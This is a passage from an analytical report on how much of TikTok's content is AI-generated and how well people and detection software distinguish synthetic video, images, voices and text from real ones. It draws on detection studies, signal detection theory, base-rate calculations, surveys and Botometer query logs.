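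That 0.5% includes posts with AI filters or audio but misses any AI content that neither the creator nor TikTok had labelled. It also predates much of the recent growth in AI video. A more recent indication is the running total of labelled content, which TikTok (2025) put at over 1.3 billion videos in November 2025. By July 2026 it had passed 3 billion items, according to C2PA, a coalition that maintains a technical standard for recording where a file came from.

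Kapwing cites the 1.3 billion as a possible sign of "sheer saturation", but a running total is hard to interpret without the number of uploads. An increase of 1.7 billion in eight months is about 7 million a day, or between 2% and 3% of the 2024 upload rate. If only about half of AI content is labelled, as Stanusch and colleagues found in search results, the true share would be around 5%. This estimate is rough because the number of uploads has probably changed since 2024 and TikTok may have added labels to older videos.

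Global production figures give a similar range. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) estimates that specialised text-to-video services will produce between 6.2 and 9.5 billion videos worldwide in 2026. If people posted each of these to TikTok once, they would make up about 6% to 10% of a year's uploads at the 2024 rate. People discard many clips and combine others into one video, which lowers the share. But the share could still exceed 10%, because the estimate leaves out edited footage and some talking avatars, and several accounts may post the same clip.

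AI posts can be a small share of uploads but a large share of views. If they make up a share *p* of uploads and get *r* times as many views on average as other posts, their share of views is *pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*). The table shows the results if AI posts are 5% of uploads.

| Average views of an AI post compared with other posts | AI share of all views |
|---|---|
| One-tenth as many | 0.5% |
| The same | 5% |
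| 10 times as many | 34% |
| 27 times as many | 59% |

For Kapwing's 59% to hold for all viewing on TikTok, the average AI post would therefore need about 27 times as many views as the average non-AI post. Some AI accounts do better. The accounts in AI Forensics' later study averaged about 103,000 views per post, roughly 40 times the average Steel and colleagues found for posts in general. But the researchers found those accounts through the For You feed, which made them more likely to find successful ones. AI posts probably have a larger share of views than of uploads if the recommender often picks them, but we can't tell from these figures how much larger.

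### Why web traffic is a different matter

Reports that bots make up more than half of web traffic do not measure any of these shares. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026), a Fortune article, reports that bots made 57.5% of web page requests in June 2026, according to Cloudflare, which provides security and other services to millions of websites. The article treats this as confirmation that non-human activity dominates the internet.

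A request is a message that software sends to a server to get a page. The programs that send requests include search engines' indexers, scrapers that copy pages, crawlers that collect training data for AI models, and agents that browse on a person's behalf. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, the researcher Sandi Besen notes that a single question to a research agent may set off about 20 searches. If each search loads one page and the person then opens one more, bots account for 20 of the 21 requests, or 95%, even though only one person was involved and no program pretended to be anyone.

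Some bots, such as the advertising-fraud bots that Read described, impersonate people, but the 57.5% figure does not separate them from other bots. It also counts only requests for web pages. Someone who spends an hour in the TikTok app mostly loads videos, and so adds little to the human count.

The figures for individual countries show that requests are a poor measure of how many users are real. Hello Partner's *Bots have now surpassed human traffic online, says Cloudflare CEO* (2026) lists bot shares of 92.8% for Gibraltar, 76.3% for Singapore and 72.4% for Ireland. These differences more plausibly reflect where the computers sending the requests are located than how many of each country's users are bots.

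Companies also disagree about when bots overtook humans. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said in June 2026 that it had just happened for the first time, while the French technology group Thales dates it to 2023. Osmonbekov explains that no single provider can see the whole web. Agents that imitate human browsing may also pass as people, and filters mistake some real visitors for bots.

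### What a sound estimate would need

A sound estimate of how much AI content TikTok's users watch would need a random sample of posts weighted by views. Steel and colleagues showed that outsiders can collect nearly all the available posts from a chosen period, and Science Feedback showed how to weight a sample by views. A study that combined the two methods would not depend on keywords or on one account's feed. At least two reviewers would need to judge each post without seeing its label. The results should list fully generated videos, partly generated videos and videos with only an AI filter separately.

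A sample of 2,000 independently drawn posts would be large enough, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. The harder problem would be AI content that the reviewers fail to recognise, which a larger sample would not fix.

An average for the whole platform would also hide differences between viewers, which researchers could measure with many test accounts. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) describes an audit that collected 36,971 videos through accounts representing users of different ages in several countries. It separated videos shown during passive scrolling from those shown before, during and after a search. The audit concerned harmful content, but the same design could test whether Kapwing's 59% is typical of new accounts.

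Limited access to data remains a serious obstacle. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets researchers request public data from very large platforms. Science Feedback and its partners asked six of them for a random sample of 200,000 posts per language, and only LinkedIn provided one. TikTok offered access to an API, which lets software request data, so the team had to build its own sample from keyword searches. Steel and colleagues note that TikTok's research API returns no posts from Canada, and cite evidence that the data it does return differ from those on the website.

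Collecting posts by ID avoids the API but cannot recover posts that have disappeared. Users had created about 12 million posts in the hour that Steel and colleagues studied, but only about 5 million were still available when the team collected them. Users had deleted many of the others or made them private, and TikTok was reviewing some. A late sample would therefore miss any AI videos that drew large audiences before TikTok or their owners took them down. TikTok has the upload counts, views and labels for these posts, so it could publish the share of views that go to labelled AI content without identifying any user. That would give outsiders a rough minimum for the share of views that go to all AI content.

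## Whether people and software can tell synthetic from real

Any count of AI content on TikTok depends on someone recognising it, and people do this poorly. In a demanding test of recent AI video, viewers identified about half of the fakes and mistook about a quarter of the real clips for fakes. The nine software detectors in the same study did no better overall.

Missing a fake and doubting something real are different errors, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show which one a person or program tends to make. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), people correctly judged 51.8% of AI-generated images and 55.8% of real ones. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) gave four AI models photographs of the kind people submit in consumer disputes, such as damaged parcels and spoiled food, mixed with AI-generated versions. The models accepted every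 real photograph but caught an average of 5.9% of the fakes from one of the strongest image generators.

The people would be right about 54% of the time on an equal mix of real and fake images, and the models about 53%. An insurer that relied on the models would pay almost every claim backed by a fake from that generator. If it relied on the people instead, it would catch half of the fakes but also suspect more than four in ten honest customers.

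### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to analyse such judgements, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to give one answer. It assumes that every clip leaves the viewer with a stronger or weaker impression of fakeness, and that the viewer answers "fake" when the impression passes some threshold. Let *H* be the share of fakes that the viewer calls fake, and *F* the share of real clips that the viewer calls fake. The function *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal distribution, in standard deviations, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Then:

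*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how far apart the average fake and the average real clip seem to the viewer. At 0, the viewer can't tell them apart. At 1, a viewer with no bias judges 69% of clips correctly, and at 2, 84%. Bias, *c*, is 0 for a viewer who makes both errors equally often, positive for one who leans towards "real" and negative for one who leans towards "fake". Someone who becomes more suspicious after reading about deepfakes, or who comes to believe that fakes are common, will catch more fakes but also judge more real clips to be fake, which lowers *c* and leaves *d′* unchanged.

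### Video

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) is a demanding video test with 271 real and 2,420 AI-generated clips, each five seconds long, silent and showing one person speaking. The researchers had an AI model describe each real clip, then gave the descriptions to seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. With three of them, they also made versions that started from the first frame of the real video.

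An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, took part in 232 sessions, judging 30 clips in each. Ten clips came from DF26 and the other 20 from Celeb-DF++ and DeepSpeak v2, two collections whose fakes mostly swap or animate faces. Half of the clips were fake, but the researchers did not tell participants this.

Viewers correctly identified 52.6% of the DF26 fakes and 76.0% of the real clips, so *H* is 0.526 and *F* is 0.240. Their *z* values are 0.065 and −0.706, which give a *d′* of 0.77 and a *c* of 0.32. The table shows the same measures for the other collections and for the easiest and hardest sources of fakes in DF26.

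| Clips | Fakes caught | Real clips recognised | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celeb-DF++ | 74.5% | 75.5% | 1.35 | 0.02 |
| DeepSpeak v2 | 69.8% | 72.8% | 1.13 | 0.04 |
| DF26, all generators | 52.6% | 76.0% | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| DF26, Grok Imagine 1.0 | 76.5% | 76.0% | 1.43 | −0.01 |
| DF26, LTX 2.3 starting from a real frame | 25.2% | 76.0% | 0.04 | 0.69 |

(The study's counts for individual generators add up to 51.1% of fakes caught, slightly below its headline figure. Using 51.1% would lower *d′* to 0.73.)

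The positive *c* shows that viewers still leaned towards "real" on DF26, but it doesn't mean they trusted these clips more. They doubted about a quarter of the real clips in all three collections, so their threshold for calling a clip fake hardly moved. The fakes changed, and more of them now look real enough to fall below that threshold. For LTX 2.3, viewers called 25.2% of the fakes and 24.0% of the real clips fake, as one would expect if they could see no difference.

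Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, tested a wider range of subject matter. They showed 87 people with no professional experience of AI or video production 18 real and 18 AI-generated clips of film scenes, historical footage and nature, again without sound. Viewers correctly identified as AI-generated 43% of the clips that a model had made from a written prompt, 49% of those in which AI had extended real footage beyond its original frame, and 79% of those in which it had animated a still image. They correctly identified 64% of the real clips as real.

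Viewers in the study by Sarfraz and colleagues correctly identified 57% of the AI-generated clips and mistook 36% of the real ones for AI. They answered "AI" about 46% of the time, although half the clips were AI-generated. These results give a *d′* of 0.53 and a *c* of 0.09, a very slight lean towards "real". The overall figures therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that viewers had a consistent bias towards assuming that clips were AI-generated. That conclusion fits nature footage better, because viewers recognised only about 48% of the real nature clips.

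*How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, by Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, describes an online quiz in which more than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements and were right 62% of the time. They did best on portraits and worst on natural and urban landscapes. People have probably had more practice at reading faces than at judging the light in a landscape.

The 79% is weak evidence that animated stills are easy to spot. Each technique contributed only six clips, two per subject, and used a different model, so a few clumsy clips could explain the result. DF26 suggests the opposite. For two of its three open generators, people found it harder to catch clips that started from a real image than clips made from text alone. The hardest clips to catch came from LTX 2.3, a newer model from the company whose software had animated the stills that Sarfraz and colleagues' viewers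 usually caught.

Newer generators generally make detection harder. American adults spot images from early versions of the generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, according to Das's *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, published by the research institute Epoch AI. In a study by Tan and colleagues, 136 people were right 64.8% of the time overall and about half the time on content from the two strongest generators.

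### Software detectors

Shykula and colleagues also tested nine research detectors on DF26. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher fakeness score than a randomly chosen real clip. A perfect detector scores 100, and random guessing scores 50. The two detectors that did best on Celeb-DF++ fell from 94.3 and 92.3 on that dataset to 49.8 and 63.1 on DF26. The best detector on DF26 scored 69.7, down from 89.9 on Celeb-DF++. Under the assumptions of signal detection theory, the viewers' *d′* of 0.77 corresponds to an AUROC of about 71, so people did about as well as the best detector.

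People and software make different mistakes. Viewers caught about three-quarters of the fakes from Grok Imagine, but eight of the nine detectors scored below 50 on them, which means they tended to rate the real clips as more fake. Every detector scored above 60 on the LTX clips that fooled people completely, and three scored about 80 or higher. The detectors must be picking up traces that people cannot see. Tan and colleagues found that people's errors were largely unrelated to those of AI models, while the four models tended to fail on the same images, so asking a second model adds less than asking a person.

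Much of the fall in scores comes from old training data. All nine detectors were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces, whereas the generators in DF26 create whole scenes. When the researchers retrained the best detector on clips from one newer generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, its score rose to 93 or more on three commercial generators that were not in its training data. But training on a second generator barely changed its average score, and training on a third lowered it.

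DF26 shows that a detector's high score on an established benchmark does not predict how well it will work on next year's videos. It does not show that software detection is hopeless, and it provides little evidence about the private systems that TikTok can retrain as new generators appear.

### Text and voice

On TikTok, people also meet automated accounts in comments and messages. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), participants chatted for five minutes with either a person or an AI system and then judged which it was. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 22% of the time, and real people only 67% of the time. Treating the AI as the fake, sensitivity (*d′*) for GPT-4 is 0.34 and response bias (*c*) is 0.27. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is far weaker than current models, so people would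 probably find today's systems at least as hard to identify.

Those participants could ask questions, whereas someone reading a comment thread usually only watches others talk. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) tested this situation in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* by giving people transcripts of earlier conversations. The readers were less accurate than the people who had asked the questions, and did worse overall than chance. They judged the best version of GPT-4 to be human more often than they did the actual humans. The below-chance result suggests that readers were relying on cues that are now misleading.

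*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that listeners thought a cloned voice and a recording of the original speaker were the same person 80% of the time. When they had to decide whether a voice was AI-generated, they correctly identified the AI voices about 60% of the time. The 80% figure is often misquoted as the rate at which people mistake AI voices for real ones. It matters most for impersonation, such as a fake call from a relative or a copy of a well-known doctor. A TikTok viewer who hears an unfamiliar narrator is in a situation closer to the one behind the 60% figure.

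A second study, *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners tended to call clones human, but overall they did not judge AI voices to be human more often than real voices. Practice may not help much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI speech but did not make their answers more accurate.

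### Confidence and skill

In Verasight's *Seven-in-ten Americans feel confident spotting AI-generated videos* (2025), 71% of 1,000 American adults were at least somewhat confident they could recognise AI videos. This includes 26% who were only "somewhat" confident, which is reasonable for someone who does a little better than chance, and 11% who were completely confident, which is harder to justify.

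The spring 2026 Yale Youth Poll compared people's confidence in spotting AI images with their performance on a test. It surveyed 3,429 registered American voters in March, 2,008 of them aged 18 to 34 (Yale Youth Poll, *What young voters think about Trump, ICE, Israel, and AI*, 2026). Participants saw two headshots from a stock photo library and two generated by Google's Nano Banana 2.0. Dozier (2026) reports in *Gen Z’s Ability to Detect AI Is Far Lower Than You’d Expect* that the younger group was overwhelmingly confident, but that 80% of them "could identify AI images only 50 percent of the time".

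That sentence has two possible meanings. If 80% identified at most one of the two AI images, the group did slightly worse than guessing, which would produce 75%. If 80% identified exactly one, one image was probably much easier than the other, because guessing would produce only 50%. On either reading, no more than 20% of the young voters identified both. Two images are too few to measure any individual's skill, and the group figures don't show whether the most confident people were also the least accurate.

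Dozier suggests that crude AI slop makes viewers overconfident by giving the impression that AI videos are still easy to identify. People watching a video feed also know when they catch a fake but usually never find out when they miss one, so experience can make them feel more skilled than they are.

### From the laboratory to the feed

A TikTok viewer has several kinds of evidence that test participants lack, including sound. Sound should make viewers somewhat better at telling synthetic from real, because a voice can fall out of sync with the lips. The words can also reveal a fake when the picture does not, as when a synthetic doctor claims that cacao unclogs arteries. The gain may be small when the cloned voice is good.

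An account's history should help viewers more than a single clip does. A five-second clip of a presenter may look real, but a profile with hundreds of near-identical presenters suggests that they are synthetic. Labels and provenance data, if they haven't been removed, can show whether a clip is synthetic without anyone having to inspect the footage. These signals help only viewers who stop to check them.

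Comments can help too if someone has already identified the fake, but early commenters in the AI Forensics sample seldom did. Commenters can also wrongly accuse real people, so a thread full of accusations may lower *c* without improving *d′*.

Participants in the tests were told to look for fakes and could replay the clips, up to ten times in DF26. A person scrolling through a feed has no such instruction and would probably miss more fakes, but also doubt fewer real videos. The evidence on viewing time is mixed. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, quick answers were close to random and accuracy rose with longer viewing. In DF26, correct answers took a median of 6.5 seconds and wrong ones 8.7, probably because people hesitated over the hardest clips. Neither study assigned viewing times at random, so neither can show how much a longer look helps.

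Detection scores also depend on how researchers choose the fakes. Sarfraz and colleagues used the best of several attempts for each clip, which makes detection harder than with typical AI output. Kellogg Insight's *Are we any good at spotting AI fakes* describes an experiment in which people became much more accurate when researchers stopped hand-picking the AI images. This suggests viewers would catch more of the average slop than laboratory scores imply. But operators on TikTok also choose among versions before they post, and the recommender then spreads the videos that hold attention.

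Operators can also pick a format that hides the flaws. Both video studies used clips of uniform, fairly high resolution. By contrast, an AI video of animals bouncing on a trampoline, which went viral in July 2025, imitated home security footage, where viewers expect a poor picture. The video fooled many viewers and had reached 244 million views on TikTok by June 2026, according to Dozier.

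## How people come to expect automation

Viewers who cannot reliably tell a synthetic clip from a real one have to fall back on an assumption, and most people grew up assuming that a photograph or video shows a real event. On 31 December 2025, according to The Keyword, the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, posted a 20-slide essay predicting that this would change. In a passage quoted by TechSpot, he wrote that people will move from "assuming what we see is real by default, to starting with skepticism" and will pay attention to who is sharing something and why. He expected the adjustment to take years.

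People who start out sceptical of an unfamiliar clip may withhold judgement until they know more, or they may treat it as machine-made until something shows otherwise. The second attitude, the presumption of automation, is much stronger. The difference matters when reading surveys, because someone who is unsure about a clip has not decided that it is fake.

Similar forecasts date back to at least 2017. The Decoder's *Instagram CEO argues humans must override their instinct to trust* compares Mosseri's essay with a warning that year by Ian Goodfellow, who co-invented an early technique for generating realistic images. Goodfellow called it "a little bit of a fluke, historically" that people had been able to rely on video as proof. In 2018, Read expected disbelief to become routine. TechSpot mentions that Sarah Jeong of The Verge had also predicted that people would soon assume by default that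 a photo is fake. The idea seems plausible to people who follow the technology, but none of these forecasts is evidence that audiences have changed.

Mosseri also has a stake in the second half of his prediction. Instagram plans to verify authentic content and display "credibility signals" about accounts. If viewers judge a clip by who posted it, a platform that vouches for accounts gains influence. A critic at Om.co (2026) wrote that the essay cast Instagram as a future referee of reality. Mosseri called this an overstatement, then repeated that the industry needs credibility signals.

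### Why people believe by default

Mosseri thinks the change will be uncomfortable because people are disposed to believe their eyes. He cites Malcolm Gladwell, who argues in *Talking to Strangers* that the benefits of easy cooperation far outweigh the harm of occasionally being deceived. The communication researcher Timothy Levine makes the same argument in truth-default theory, which he outlines on his web page *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*. According to the theory, people believe what others tell them unless something triggers doubt, and most of the time they do not consider that they might be deceived.

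People believe messages by default because doubting every one would take too much effort. In *When to believe lies*, Levine calls checking every piece of incoming information "an unthinkable burden". Believing is also usually correct. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) explains that, in Levine's theory, deception is rare and a few prolific liars account for most of it. The paper gives hidden goals, inconsistencies and warnings from third parties as examples of what triggers doubt.

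In psychology experiments, researchers often have assistants pose as fellow participants. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) notes that the real participants detect them at a rate close to zero, whereas people told to sort lies from truths average 54% accuracy. Someone who comes across a synthetic presenter while scrolling through TikTok is more like the unsuspecting participants.

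People still lean towards belief after something has made them suspicious. Levine found this in his first deception experiment, published in 1990, and says he has never seen a lean towards disbelief in his own data. Viewers in the study by Shykula and colleagues also leaned towards belief, answering "real" about 55% of the time across the three video collections, although half the clips were fake.

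These findings count against assuming automation by default, but they come from settings in which honesty was common or the test was evenly balanced. Levine himself recommends trust only where most people are honest and being fooled does little harm, and he argues that suspicion helps where deception is pervasive or especially damaging. Mosseri's forecast implies that online images are moving from the first situation to the second.

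The adaptive lie detector account, a rival to truth-default theory, makes it easier to see how the default could flip. Levine and Street (2024) compare the two theories in *Lie–truth judgments*. On the adaptive account, people weigh each piece of information by how useful it seems. When they have no useful cues, they make what Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, call an "educated guess", based on the fact that most communication is honest. The theories agree on much of people's behaviour but suggest different reactions to a feed that becomes mostly synthetic. The adaptive account suggests that people's guess should change once they learn that most videos are synthetic, whereas truth-default theory suggests that they should go on believing each video until something triggers doubt. Frequent warnings, or repeatedly finding out that they have been fooled, could be that trigger.

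General distrust may also have little effect on individual judgements. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* reports three preregistered studies in which people who trusted others less were not noticeably less likely to judge particular statements true. However, the studies measured trust in people, and a viewer can trust other people while believing that software makes half of their feed.

Some people may already be inclined to suspect that a text is machine-written. In *Eroding the Truth-Default*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 154 participants to rate short news texts as human or machine-written. One group consistently chose machine-written, another tended to choose human-written, and a third showed no clear pattern. These groups are only suggestive, because each person gave about six ratings, mostly of text from older models. Average ratings also drifted towards "human" early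 in a session. Loth and colleagues interpret this as people learning to detect AI, but it could equally mean that participants became less suspicious.

### What a reasonable viewer should expect

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a video is synthetic once a viewer has formed an impression of it. The answer depends on the base rate, *p*, which is the share of synthetic videos in the feed before the viewer inspects any one of them. It also depends on the viewer's *H* (fakes caught) and *F* (real videos doubted). For a video that looks real:

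P(synthetic, given that it looks real) = *p*(1 − *H*) / [*p*(1 − *H*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*)]

The viewers in Shykula and colleagues' study caught 52.6% of the newest fakes and doubted 24% of the real videos. At those rates, if they watched 1,000 videos and 100 were synthetic, about 47 of the synthetic videos and 684 of the 900 real ones would look real to them. About 6% of the videos that looked real (47 of 731) would therefore be synthetic. If 600 of the 1,000 were synthetic, 284 synthetic videos and 304 real ones would look real, and the share would rise to 48%.

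| Share of videos that are synthetic | Probability that a video is synthetic if it looks real | Probability that a video is synthetic if it looks fake |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 20% |
| 30% | 21% | 48% |
| 60% | 48% | 77% |
| 80% | 71% | 90% |

When fewer than about 31% of videos are synthetic, even a video that looks fake is more likely to be real than synthetic. Between about 31% and 62%, a viewer who wants to be right as often as possible should go by appearance. Above about 62%, even a video that looks real is more likely to be synthetic, so it becomes reasonable to presume automation.

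The shares in the table are hypothetical, and the error rates come from one kind of clip, a short silent video of a person speaking. The share of fakes at which a video that looks real is equally likely to be real or fake would differ for other generators. It is 76% for Grok Imagine, whose fakes viewers caught 76.5% of the time. It is 50% for the hardest fakes, which viewers doubted about as often as real clips. In that case, a video's appearance provides almost no information, and the viewer can rely only on the base rate. The calculation also assumes fixed error rates, so it ignores any change in the viewer's bias.

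The probability at which a viewer should treat a video as synthetic depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, so it isn't always 50%. If being fooled would do someone nine times as much harm as wrongly doubting a real video, they should treat a video as synthetic once the probability passes 10%. At the same error rates, a convincing video reaches that probability when only about 15% of videos are synthetic. Someone watching a cat video for fun can therefore be more trusting than someone deciding whether to buy a supplement.

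Viewers do not know what share of videos is synthetic, and their own suspicions are a poor guide to it. If the true share were 10%, the viewers in this calculation would think 27% of videos were fake, and about four-fifths of those would be real. If the true share were 60%, they would think only 41% were fake. People who estimate the share from what looks fake to them would therefore guess too high when synthetic videos are rare and too low when they are common.

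The share of synthetic videos also varies widely by topic within TikTok. If Kapwing's slop figures for fashion (1.3%) and children's videos (57.4%) were the true synthetic shares and the same error rates applied, a fashion video that looked fake would have about a 3% chance of being synthetic, and a children's video that looked real would have about a 46% chance. Applying the same presumption to every video on the app would therefore be badly wrong for at least one of these topics.

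A mixture of real and synthetic content may itself create distrust. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in marketplace reviews, cites earlier research on the Replicant Effect, in which people trust AI-written content less when they believe that only some of the content around it is AI-generated. TikTok mixes the two kinds, so viewers have to keep guessing which one they are watching.

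### What people say they do

*A Report on AI Content Detection & Reality* presents a 2026 YouGov survey of more than a thousand Americans, commissioned by the online publication ZINE. 61% said that several times a week they came across content they could not identify as AI or real, and about a third said this happened daily. Asked what they do with such content, 52% said they search to verify it, 23% ignore it, 12% assume it is fake and 2% assume it is real.

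ZINE concludes that Americans now default to "this is fake" six times more often than to "this is real". The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion is misleading because three-quarters of respondents chose neither answer and said that they search or move on. The ratio also depends on about 20 people who assume that such content is real. In a simple random sample of 1,000, sampling error alone would put the ratio anywhere between about four and ten. If 4% had chosen "real" instead of 2%, the ratio would have been three, and public opinion would have looked much the same.

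The larger problem is that the question covered only content people already doubted. Someone who accepts a video without a thought, whether it is synthetic or real, never counts it as questionable. The survey therefore shows what people say they do once something has made them doubt, but not what they assume about the hundreds of other videos in their feed.

The 52% who say they search is probably too high. ZINE questions the figure because checking takes time and a third of the country reports seeing such content every day. A quick search takes less effort than the hours ZINE describes spending to validate a single statistic, but people also like to describe themselves as careful. ZINE also gives verification rates of 58% for men and 61% for women. These cannot both exceed the overall rate for the same behaviour, so they probably include other kinds of checking.

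In the survey, more liberals than conservatives said they search when they see questionable content (63% versus 42%), and fewer said they ignore it (16% versus 33%). The two groups differed much less in how often they assume it is fake (11% versus 14%). ZINE suggests that a significant fraction of the country now takes a "default fake" stance, which leads people to reject legitimate content as often as illegitimate content. The survey did not test this, and a person who scrolls past a doubtful video has not necessarily rejected it.

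Age differences are hard to interpret too. Only 20% of Generation Z reported daily encounters with content whose origin they could not identify, compared with 41% of baby boomers. Older people may be more alert to fakes or have more of them in their feeds, and younger people may fail to notice the ones they see. More of Generation Z were confident that they could spot fakes (72%, compared with 53% of boomers), but confidence is weak evidence of skill.

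Polls that repeat a question over time are more useful for testing a prediction about change. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that 58% of respondents in the Reuters Institute's 2025 Digital News Report were concerned about telling truth from falsehood online. iMEdD Lab reports 62% for the 2026 edition. EMARKETER's *Social platforms overtake news sites, redefining digital media reach* gives a 2026 figure of 65% for the United States. The four-point rise between editions is modest, and the concern also covers lies written by people.

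In surveys by the security company Malwarebytes, the share of adults who said they could no longer tell real from AI-generated content rose much more steeply, from 66% in 2025 to 85% in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *9 out of 10 people can no longer distinguish real from AI-generated*. The 2026 survey covered 1,500 people in the United States, Britain, Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Malwarebytes sells protection against online fraud, so it benefits from public worry about fakes.

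American polls on confidence do not show a similar drop. In Verasight's *Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content*, 57% of adults said in the summer of 2025 that they were at least somewhat confident they could recognise AI content, and ZINE's figure for 2026 was 59%. Results also vary widely between pollsters. A Pew survey in June 2025 found that 53% of Americans were not confident, according to MarketingProfs' *More Concerned Than Excited*, whereas Verasight put that share at 34% less than two months later. This 19-percentage-point gap is as large as the entire increase in the Malwarebytes survey, so a change in wording or sampling could produce an increase of that size even if public opinion stayed the same.

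Global Strategy Group's *The “Dead Internet Theory” Is Looking Less Theoretical* contains the poll that comes closest to measuring whether people expect automation. The consultancy found in 2026 that 59% of American voters believe the content they encounter online is often shaped by AI. "Shaped" could cover a post that someone wrote and then polished with a chatbot, and "often" does not mean "usually". A voter could agree with the statement and still assume that an unfamiliar TikTok account belongs to a person.

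### Whom Twitter users checked

People's behaviour provides a test that does not rely on self-reports. In *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, Elmas (2026) analysed server logs from September 2020 to June 2023 for Botometer, a public Indiana University tool that scores Twitter accounts from 0 (human-like) to 1 (bot-like). Researchers and programs had submitted most of the 251 million queries in bulk, so Elmas removed users who made more than 500 queries in a day or worked faster than a human could read the results. Elmas also removed repeat queries by the same user on the same day, which left 1.18 million checks of about 835,000 accounts.

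Those checks average about 1,100 a day on a platform with hundreds of millions of users. Most people who doubted an account must have ignored their doubts or used some other method, such as reading its old posts. Among the people who used Botometer, 83% appeared in the logs on only one day. This gives some support to the suspicion in ZINE that people overstate how often they verify things, though a web search is more familiar than a specialised tool.

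The accounts that people checked did not fit the popular image of a bot as a new, empty profile. Elmas compared them with a broad sample of active Twitter accounts:

| Feature | Checked accounts | Comparison sample |
|---|---|---|
| Median age of account | 1,418 days | 728 days |
| No more than 30 days old | 4.4% | 9.2% |
| Median followers | 591 | 154 |
| Median lifetime posts | 6,461 | 3,993 |
| Automatically generated name ending in digits | 9.6% | 8.8% |

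Checked accounts were also more likely to post about politics, cryptocurrency or things for sale. Users seldom checked fans of Korean pop groups, who often post repetitively and in great volume. Elmas interprets this to mean that people suspect accounts more for what they advocate than for how automated they look, which fits earlier research on "bot" as an insult in political arguments. But English speakers used Botometer the most, and they may have come across fewer fan accounts.

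The timing of checks suggests that people were usually reacting to something an account had just done. On the day someone first checked an account, it appeared in a 1% sample of Twitter posts 24% of the time, compared with 16.5% on a randomly chosen day. This is closer to the triggers described in truth-default theory than to a standing assumption that accounts are automated. The logs cannot rule out such an assumption, however, because a person who already assumes strangers are bots has no reason to check them.

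Suspicion was mostly spread across many accounts, 85% of which were checked only once. Elmas counted a spike whenever at least five different users checked the same account on one day, and found 1,859 spikes. In October 2021, the rate rose from about 21 a month to 75. The largest spike came on 5 August 2022, when 217 users checked Elon Musk's account. His legal dispute with Twitter over its number of bots dominated the news that week, and many of these users were probably curious rather than suspicious. In January 2023, 212 little-known accounts, most with names ending in strings of digits, had spikes over four days. This looks like a coordinated, or at least simultaneous, hunt for spam bots.

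Publicity about bots may have encouraged checking, but the evidence is weak. Months with more Google searches for "twitter bots" tended to have more spikes (a correlation of 0.48). The two were high during the same broad periods, but their month-to-month changes were unrelated (0.03).

Users' suspicions matched bot scores only loosely. The median Botometer score of a checked account was 0.35. Only 16.5% of checked accounts scored 0.8 or higher, the range that people usually read as bot-like, while 31.5% scored 0.2 or lower and looked human. Accounts that drew a spike had a higher median score, 0.63, and 28% of them were in the bot-like range. By August 2026, Twitter, now called X, had suspended 22% of the accounts that drew spikes, compared with an estimated 13% of all checked accounts.

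Agreement among several users was therefore a better sign of automation than one user's doubt, but it could still be wrong. A Botometer score is a software estimate, and a platform can suspend an account for reasons other than automation. The scores also cover only accounts that somebody chose to check, so they do not show how much better users did than random selection would have.

Some users explained their judgements after seeing a score. Those who called an account a bot, or partly automated, mainly cited how often it posted, its political content and signs that it was working with other accounts. Of those who called an account human, 88% cited identity, for example by saying they owned the account or knew its owner. This supports the second half of Mosseri's prediction, that people will look at who is posting. It also fits Levine's argument that people outside the laboratory detect lies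 more through background knowledge and checkable facts than through a speaker's manner, but such knowledge is hard to get on a For You feed.

The Botometer logs predate today's models, ending seven months after the release of ChatGPT, when Twitter's tighter limits on data access shut the tool down. They also cover a platform built mainly around text. In 2021, a user could catch a crude bot by noticing that it posted the same sentence fifty times. A current language model can reword the sentence every time, and a video generator can give each version a different face.

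## What general suspicion does to true content and real people

When viewers grow more suspicious of everything on TikTok, they believe both fake and genuine videos less, which helps only if belief in the fakes falls more. Discernment is researchers' term for the gap between people's belief in true items and their belief in false ones. Blanket doubt lowers both by a similar amount, so people believe true items less and their discernment stays the same.

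Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles in which about 194,000 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of news. They illustrate their measures with average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.60 for true news and 0.36 for false news, which gives a discernment of 0.24. Suppose that a wave of stories about deepfakes takes 0.10 off both ratings. If the ratings are treated as the share of items a reader believes, this is the effect on someone who sees 1,000 items, 50 of them false:

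| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of true items believed | 60% | 50% |
| Share of false items believed | 36% | 26% |
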